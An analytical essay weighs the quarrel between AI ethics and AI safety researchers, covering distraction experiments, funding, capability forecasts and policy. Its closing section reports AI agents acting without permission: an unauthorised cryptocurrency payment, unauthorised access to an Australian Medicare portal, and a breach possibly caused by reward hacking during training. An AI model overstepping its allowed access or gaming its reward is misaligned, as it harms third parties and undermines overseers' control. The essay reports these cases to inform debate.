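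AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, offers a third version. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp observe that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. Profits continue unless AI escapes control, and then nobody will be left to care about profits. Worker protection or environmental limits would cost money now. This is a good explanation of why companies pay for safety research, but it fails as a criticism of people who want development to stop, since a halt would cost the companies more than almost any rule on bias.

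### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more ambitious criticism in a 2024 paper that groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements share a hope that technology will remake humanity, and often an interest in settling space or creating digital people. Rationalism here means the online community around Yudkowsky's writings, not the older school of philosophy.

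Häggström disagrees with the argument but summarizes it as claiming that AI safety and accelerationism both grew out of the seven movements, which Gebru and Torres connect to eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Because of this shared origin, according to Torres, even safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown can't be trusted. Torres says they will join the accelerationists in the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved, and regards that race as a Western and colonial project that cannot turn out well.

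Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety but race anyway, and that until about 2022 many safety researchers avoided talk of slowing down for fear of seeming hostile to technology. But he objects to how Gebru and Torres make their case. They quote Hinton saying that replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias, but leave out the rest of the sentence, in which he says that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The omission is serious because those words contradict the picture of a safety community indifferent to present harms.

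A belief can be true even if its origins are disreputable, so ancestry alone gives the argument little support. The argument can, however, support a prediction that safety researchers will stop backing restrictions once they are confident about alignment. Some evidence fits this prediction, such as the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition that could end after scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. But the second condition gives the public a veto, which Torres's prediction would not lead us to expect. A legislator who wants the restriction today can also accept support for it from people who may later want it lifted.

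Müller and Spielkamp make a better argument against longtermism because they examine its reasoning rather than its origins. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of lives at stake. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and only the eight billion people alive today count, it saves eight lives on average. If 10^58 future people also count, a figure that Bender has ridiculed, it saves 10^49. By this measure, no law against discrimination can compete, however well it works. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are personal judgments collected from experts, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss, and that such calculations leave no room for rights that nobody may trade away. They also suspect that the method undervalues complex causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to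 cooperate against any existential threat, but that chain of effects is hard to quantify.

Häggström replies effectively by leaving future people out of the argument. He still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes using it in public, because a threat to everyone alive is reason enough. If the chance of extinction were 10%, a policy that cut it to 9% would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, on average. This answers the complaint that imaginary people outweigh real ones, though the objection about invented probabilities still applies to the 10%. To justify ignoring the risk, a critic would then have to argue that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction.

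### Do ethics researchers deny what AI can do?

Häggström makes a charge common among safety researchers, that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it, and that their arguments tend to fail when they do. He suggests three psychological reasons: they have repeated the comparison with science fiction until they believe it; those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to fit a disaster that kills everyone into that view; and talk of the distant future has made the danger seem less urgent. Häggström calls this speculative, and it has the same weakness as the marketing charge, because explaining why people might hold a belief does not show whether the belief is true.

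Some critics do say things that fit the charge. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), Bender predicts that superintelligence is "never gonna happen" and calls AI agents text generators connected to other software. When Krueger says in a clip that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, rejects the claim and asks for evidence. Krueger was broadly right, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

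Their best defence is that the rules they want do not depend on how capable AI systems are. A faulty face-recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest whether or not a better system exists. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender also complains that the phrase "outran the paper" and that many people who use it misunderstand her work. The charge also does not fit the whole field. Müller and Spielkamp write that "highly capable models already demand urgent governance" and say they take long-term risks seriously.

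Still, the defence covers only the rules that ethics researchers ask for. It gives them no reason to oppose a treaty on superintelligence. To oppose one, they would have to argue either that superintelligence is not coming or that a treaty would take attention that other problems need.

### Three proposals for working together

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way around such disagreements in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on a particular rule without settling their disagreement about principles. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend the method when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem cannot wait.

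Stix and Maas support the case for unity with historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public feud between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field lost a chance to push for responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, kept up contacts with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Three or four cases can't prove that unity works, and the missile scientists had a much narrower target than "AI policy", though Stix and Maas also advise choosing a narrow target.

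They suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation, covert manipulation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. They warn that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, or end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, it may stop at a vague principle such as "developers should ensure responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement and achieve nothing. A certification scheme with named tests would be a real agreement. By this standard, watermarking was a usable agreement in 2023, but the FAccT statement was too general to be one. Such agreements work only where both sides' diagnoses support the same rule. One could not have settled the dispute over the pause, because whether to stop at GPT-4 depends on what one fears.

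Häggström's alliance against the accelerationists would go further. He borrows its central argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". This is true of a chatbot that produces slurs its developer tried to prevent, but not of a system that monitors warehouse workers exactly as their employer intends. Much of AI ethics concerns the second kind of case, where better control gives more power to the person who already has it. An alliance therefore needs an agenda that includes control over companies as well as models.

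Bristow and colleagues make more modest proposals. They would have institutions give different teams responsibility for different risks, bring together people from many disciplines, test disputed claims where possible, and let the public contribute to some decisions. They also ask people to become "surprising validators", who say openly when the other side is right. This helps only if someone repeats what the validators say, and the 2023 exchange shows how easily that fails. Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, but the press led with their accusation of fearmongering. Hinton said that bias was urgent, but Gebru and Torres cut his sentence when they quoted him.

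### The quarrel in 2026

In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" with Tegmark, Krueger and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders regretted that there had been no pause and no treaty like those on nuclear weapons. On 4 May, Bender and Hanna spent most of an hour on their podcast mocking the event with Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. Krueger, whose name appears near Gebru's on the FAccT statement, was one of their main targets.

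Maréchal, Bender and Hanna raise serious objections among the jokes. Maréchal argues that nuclear weapons are real and controlled by humans, whereas the panel blamed an imaginary machine and so excused the people who build and profit from AI. Bender doubts the analogy with arms treaties because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. This objection is weak, since countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that private companies made. Hanna's objection is stronger. She thinks Tegmark would be content with the rest of the industry if it gave up superintelligence, which would leave the companies' concentrated power untouched.

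Maréchal also rejects the kind of alliance Häggström wants. She says that progressives in Washington are befriending effective altruists because both oppose the tech right, and calls this the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". She points to the money that effective altruists are putting into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. A shared opponent is a poor basis for trust, but that doesn't mean the two groups should refuse to support the same bill.

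The marketing charge returned in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". It would be odd marketing, because investors do not usually pay more for a company whose safety staff say its product may kill them. However, two people's candour does not clear the executives, who were the target of Gebru's charge the following month.

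Safety advocates' demands have grown since 2023, when the pause letter called on laboratories to pause for six months. Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both called for stronger AI oversight at a September rally, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. A July letter, which Fortune (2026) covered, called for international coordination to build tools for slowing AI.

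Ethics researchers' demands have changed much less. Gebru still wants companies to answer for their products, but she now puts more stress on existing laws. Data centres have become a larger complaint. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she describes their environmental toll and says they aren't really necessary. The tone on podcasts is harsher than it was in the 2023 statement, while AlgorithmWatch's paper acknowledges long-term risks and asks for "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". The two sides are about as close on liability and disclosure as they were in 2023. They are further apart on limits to development, because the safety side now asks for far more and its sharpest critics still think there is nothing to limit.

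## Whether talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms

Critics of the 2023 letters often said that warnings about extinction distract from harms that are already happening. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected safety researchers to make the reverse complaint too.

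The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines three claims. The first is that people who hear warnings of extinction worry less about discrimination or lost jobs, which researchers can test with an experiment. The second is that safety research takes money from ethics research. Unequal budgets can't show this, because a donor to safety research might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, not ethics research. The third is that the warnings lead lawmakers to neglect present harms. Testing this would require comparing what legislatures worked on before and after the warnings spread.

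Häggström points out that talk of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If the total attention paid to AI's harms is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But warnings about extinction may also increase the total. Suppose a legislature holds 40 hearings on AI in one year, 30 of them about present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to hold 80 the next year, 40 of them about present harms. The share of hearings about present harms falls from three quarters to half, but their number rises by ten.

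Timing alone is weak evidence that talk of extinction affected ethics research, because ChatGPT arrived just before the warnings spread. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success drew interest and investment into AI, which in turn raised concern about extinction. Any change in ethics research after 2022 might therefore be an effect of the AI boom.

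### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the best test of the claim about public concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

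The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

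Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: "capability" (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), "likelihood" (the chance of it happening within ten years) and "impact" (how much it would matter if it did). The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

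| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Existential risks: capability | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

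The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Ratings of immediate risks rose in six of the seven results, and one of those rises was significant. The ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass an uncorrected test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Study 3, which they ran partly as a replication, found a slight rise. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect on perceived impact is still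 possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the article's title. People read five headlines and answered questions in the same sitting, so the experiments can't show what years of news coverage do. Asking about the immediate harms also reminded everyone of them. If extinction stories push a wrongful arrest off the front page, readers may never hear of the arrest, and a survey that describes it to them can't detect that they missed it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and for a petition, which is closer to what ethics researchers care about, but the article's main text gives results only for the ratings.

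No one appears to have published a direct replication. Häggström cites an earlier, preliminary experiment, with only 82 respondents, in which people who had first thought about AI safety showed more support for work on ethics problems. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation, though this correlation could simply mean that some people worry more about everything.

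Longer exposure can change minds far more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether concern about those fell. The attendees had also chosen to come and were already far more worried than most people.

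Talk of extinction may not take much public attention from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective.

### Do researchers who fear extinction worry less about other harms?

Surveys of AI researchers show that both kinds of concern are common, but they rarely show whether the same people hold both. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. Each was asked to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks.

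The figure is less striking beside the others. Bias came to 4.5%, privacy to 4.0% and malicious use, the most common worry, to 10.6%. The answers were sorted into about 50 categories, so almost any single worry looks rare. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment are separate categories that together come to as much as 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Respondents also gave only one worry, so the figures leave out their other concerns. Misinformation was the top worry in 8.8% of answers, but when the same researchers could pick several harms from a list, 77% chose it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

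O'Donovan and colleagues found one pattern that runs against the distraction claim. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%). They were much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). These are differences between groups, so they do not show that the same people worried about both extinction and privacy.

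A 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers suggests a larger overlap. Half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and Gizmodo reports that more than 80% had substantial or extreme concern about misinformation. If both figures hold for the whole group, at least 30% must belong to both categories. The extinction figure may be too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

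Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The five risks they rated most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. These risks would fit the agenda of a conference in either community. The experts also gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even with practical safeguards, to environmental harm and to inequality and unemployment. "Catastrophic" covered a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, which helps explain why so many risks exceeded 10%. These averages can't show whether individuals trade one concern off against another, but someone could check using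 the published data.

Some surveys of experts' views on AI risk leave out present harms. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 111 experts divided roughly into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field describes the second group as more focused on future risks than on current ones, but respondents rated only nine statements, none of which was about a current harm such as bias.

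### Would the money have gone to the other field?

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is large and growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough because they count some money twice when it passes from one funder to another. More than half of the 2026 total is also $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for catastrophic risks, which may not all concern AI. Counts of Coefficient's past giving vary widely, partly because its public database omits some of its biggest grants, including one of $160 million.

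The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in 2025 with $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about one eighteenth of Manifund's 2026 total. But Humanity AI is one coalition, while Manifund tries to cover the main donors of a whole field. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, and some of the money will go to artists and schools rather than to research on AI's harms. The shared fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The AI Now Institute received $500,000 from the fund, according to the Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title. MacArthur separately gave the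 institute $2 million for work on national security and AI.

AI safety has far more philanthropic money than AI ethics. It took that money from ethics only if its donors would otherwise have funded ethics work, and the other causes they support are some evidence of whether they would have.

| Funder | AI money | What else it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025 | About a dozen causes, including malaria prevention |
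| Macroscopic | $30 million in 2025 | Animal welfare, reason and democracy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025 | Climate change, animal welfare |
| Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network | Part of Humanity AI | Reducing inequality |
| Mellon and Doris Duke foundations | Part of Humanity AI | The humanities |
| Mozilla Foundation, Siegel Family Endowment | Part of Humanity AI | Equitable technology |

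A funder's AI grants probably draw money mainly from its other causes. If Coefficient lost interest in AI, its money would more likely go to malaria or pandemics than to audits of hiring software. The Mellon Foundation's AI grants probably come at the expense of other work in the humanities. A few donors support both communities. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Packard is also a member of Humanity AI, though the $450,000 is tiny next to that coalition's $500 million.

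A preliminary study that Häggström cites found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the rest of 2023 after extinction became news, although too much else was happening that year to say why. The Ford Foundation, for instance, gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ethics research might still have grown faster if it hadn't been competing with concerns about extinction.

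Displacement is more plausible where one budget covers both fields. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, runs a single "AI resilience" programme for model safety, defence against biological and cyber threats, and AI's effects on young people. Money spent on one of these can't go to the others. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders can't see how it divides the money.

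Governments and companies may face the same choice. A ministry that sets aside a fixed sum for research on AI's harms can spend it on testing for bias or for dangerous capabilities. Manifund covers only philanthropy, and there seems to be no comparable breakdown of public or company spending. This is a serious gap, since governments are now major funders of safety research.

### What lawmakers did with their time

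There is no good study of whether warnings about extinction changed what legislatures worked on. A useful one would sort bills and hearings by subject for several years before and after March 2023, and report both the number on present harms and their share of the total. It would also need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, perhaps by comparing countries where the warnings got different amounts of coverage.

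The evidence is scattered and mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it can also let an issue fall off the agenda without anyone having decided to remove it.

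*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term dangers the committee listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The list did not include discrimination, so the warning about distraction did not by itself draw attention to the central concerns of AI ethics.

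The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the Zurich experiments did not examine funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that distraction would be most likely when people talk abstractly about systems that do not exist yet and explicitly play down current harms. A bill that requires tests of existing models for both bias and dangerous capabilities would meet neither condition.

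### The verdict on each claim

The evidence on public concern goes against the distraction claim. Reading about extinction makes people more worried about extinction and does not reliably make them less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. This finding covers only brief exposure in two countries in 2024. Results could differ for people who have followed the subject for months, especially after a year like 2026, when warnings became much more common and more alarming. For example, Axios quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as writing that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that "most people could die".

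The claim that talk of extinction takes money from work on present harms is unproven. It is probably false for the largest private donors, most of whom would otherwise have spent the money on neither field. The claim is stronger for governments, companies and the OpenAI Foundation, where both fields may draw on the same budget, but ethics researchers would still need to show that a particular ethics budget shrank or that a funder turned down ethics work to pay for safety.

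It is still unclear whether talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from present harms, and this is the question that matters most to the policy dispute. If it did, an ethics researcher would have good reason to oppose a hearing on superintelligence even while agreeing with every proposal made there. Counting bills and hearings by subject would do more to settle the question than another survey of public opinion.

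## The dispute over how capable AI is and how fast it will change society

The argument over how lawmakers should spend their time depends partly on how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. If many AI products can't do what their sellers promise, lawmakers would do better to inspect those products than to hold hearings on superintelligence. But if AI is improving as fast as many safety researchers think, a law that covers only today's products will be out of date before it takes effect.

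### The case that AI often does not work

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argued that many AI systems already in use did not work. Michigan's fraud-detection program wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for cheating on unemployment benefits. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face-recognition system after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

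Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from a public database of AI incidents and sorted them by what had gone wrong. They illustrated each kind of failure with well-known examples.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Predicting from a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Bad engineering | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose builders had to discard two thirds of their records as faulty |
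| Failure after release | A search engine that presented a list of things not to do during a seizure as advice |
| False or inflated claims | "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

These cases show how AI fails but not how often, because the researchers kept only cases in which a failure had caused harm.

Raji and colleagues mainly object that critics of AI share the industry's assumption that its products work. People who audit hiring software, for example, usually check that it selects applicants from different groups at similar rates, but seldom check that it picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit. Raji and colleagues want regulators to ask first whether a product works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Showing that a product doesn't work is also easier than proving it unfair,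 and existing law often covers such failures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

The argument has somewhat influenced both sides. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies it to American rules on "impossible AI", and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that don't work.

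Raji and colleagues also used this argument against AI safety. They wrote that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. This is the weakest part of the paper, because an unreliable system can be dangerous. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 is dangerous because its designers can't get it to do what they mean. A system can also fail at the task its owner set and still be good at something harmful.

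### The case for rules that look ahead

Safety researchers reply that AI capability grows faster than legislatures can act. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. They expected superhuman AI to change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

AI could become much more capable between a law's first draft and its enforcement. METR, a safety non-profit, estimates how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Kokotajlo put the doubling time for that length at four months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). If a law took two years to go from first draft to enforcement, the length would double six times, so lawmakers who had in mind a system that could do an hour's work would be regulating one that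 could do 64 hours' work. With a doubling time of five and a half months, the group's previous estimate, it would be about 21 hours.

This is a good reason to write rules that apply once a model reaches a certain ability. Such a rule imposes little burden if the ability never arrives, so even a sceptic can accept it. It is a weaker reason for restrictions that start now, which impose a heavy burden if the forecast is wrong. The trend also comes from coding, where success is fairly easy to measure, and it can't show how quickly a hospital or a court will change.

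### Two sides look for their disagreement

In the same month that *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop whose participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

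Much of their agreement depends on how they defined "strong AGI", which they took to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. All of them thought that AI would be a normal technology until it reached that point, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They expected AI to beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but none would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

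They also agreed on many policies. They wrote that alignment is unsolved and that current AI must not control critical systems. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They thought it would be dangerous for a company to secretly make rapid gains in AI capability, though they disagreed about whether such gains were likely.

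| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | AI automates AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Only through feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace |
| When? | Median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | Not soon; people will do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
| Do test scores predict usefulness? | Some are important evidence | Poorly |
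| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | For weaker systems only | They will help manage the effects of AI |

Kapoor and Narayanan said their view would have failed if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, and they thought it more likely that they were wrong if AI began to improve itself. The other three named no observation that would make them give up their view, but their later forecasts show that they respond to measurements of how much AI speeds up coding and research.

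Neither group speaks for a whole community. Kapoor and Narayanan used to write about AI's present failures in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, later renamed AI as Normal Technology, but many ethics researchers would not accept their position. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) rejects any middle ground that recognises the harms but leaves room for "responsible" use. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. On the safety side, the three *AI 2027* authors had median estimates up to five years apart, and many safety researchers expect a longer wait. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that calling ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" is an oversimplification, and the exchange supports their warning.

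### What both groups wrote a year later

All six authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a prediction that already looks too cautious. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026, after mathematicians had sought one for more than 160 years.

Both groups published again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. This was a sudden change from August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even Kokotajlo gave at most a 50% chance that AI would be able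 to replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

Their main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

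This surprising result deserves attention, but it depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the overall factor were 1.3, AI's contribution could be no higher, and much of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. Several of the group's other methods extend trends in what companies report about their own use of AI, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that these reports may be too optimistic.

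The forecasts in *AI 2027* have a mixed but respectable record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Someone who took the scenario literally would have expected too much too soon, but would still have been closer than someone who dismissed it.

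Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously enough to study it. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may find promising drugs sooner, for instance, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

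They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Mathematics is the clearest example of the first kind, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In one of their own open-ended tests, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them.

Some work in AI research is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and some isn't, such as deciding which idea deserves a year of effort. If progress is limited mostly by the checkable work, automating that work could produce the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues expect. If it is limited mostly by work that is hard to check, progress should level off as AI runs out of checkable work. It would therefore be strong evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view if AI agents regularly wrote papers that passed expert review, while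 a speed-up that stalled when AI was doing nearly all the coding would be strong evidence against the view of Lifland and colleagues.

The two groups now agree more about what AI can do, but their views on how to respond have diverged. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or slowdown. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient and expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

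### Agents that acted without permission

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

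In another case, OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In June, during internal training and evaluation, its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that one agent reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the authorities in September, through a general email address. The company conceded in October that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

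Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that another OpenAI incident, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, may have happened because automated graders failed to notice cheating during training and so rewarded it. This is reward hacking, as in the example of the cleaning robot that switches off its camera.

A company's own list can't show how often agents misbehave, since it covers only what the company found. In most of the cases Forlini describes, an agent pursued its assigned task by means that nobody had authorised, and none of them amounts to a takeover. But they make it harder to separate present harm from future risk. The Medicare breach has a date and an identifiable victim, and it raises questions about consent and accountability that ethics researchers have asked for years. It is also a small loss of control, of the kind safety researchers expect to become more dangerous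 as agents gain ability and access. Raji and colleagues could classify it as a case of missing safeguards.

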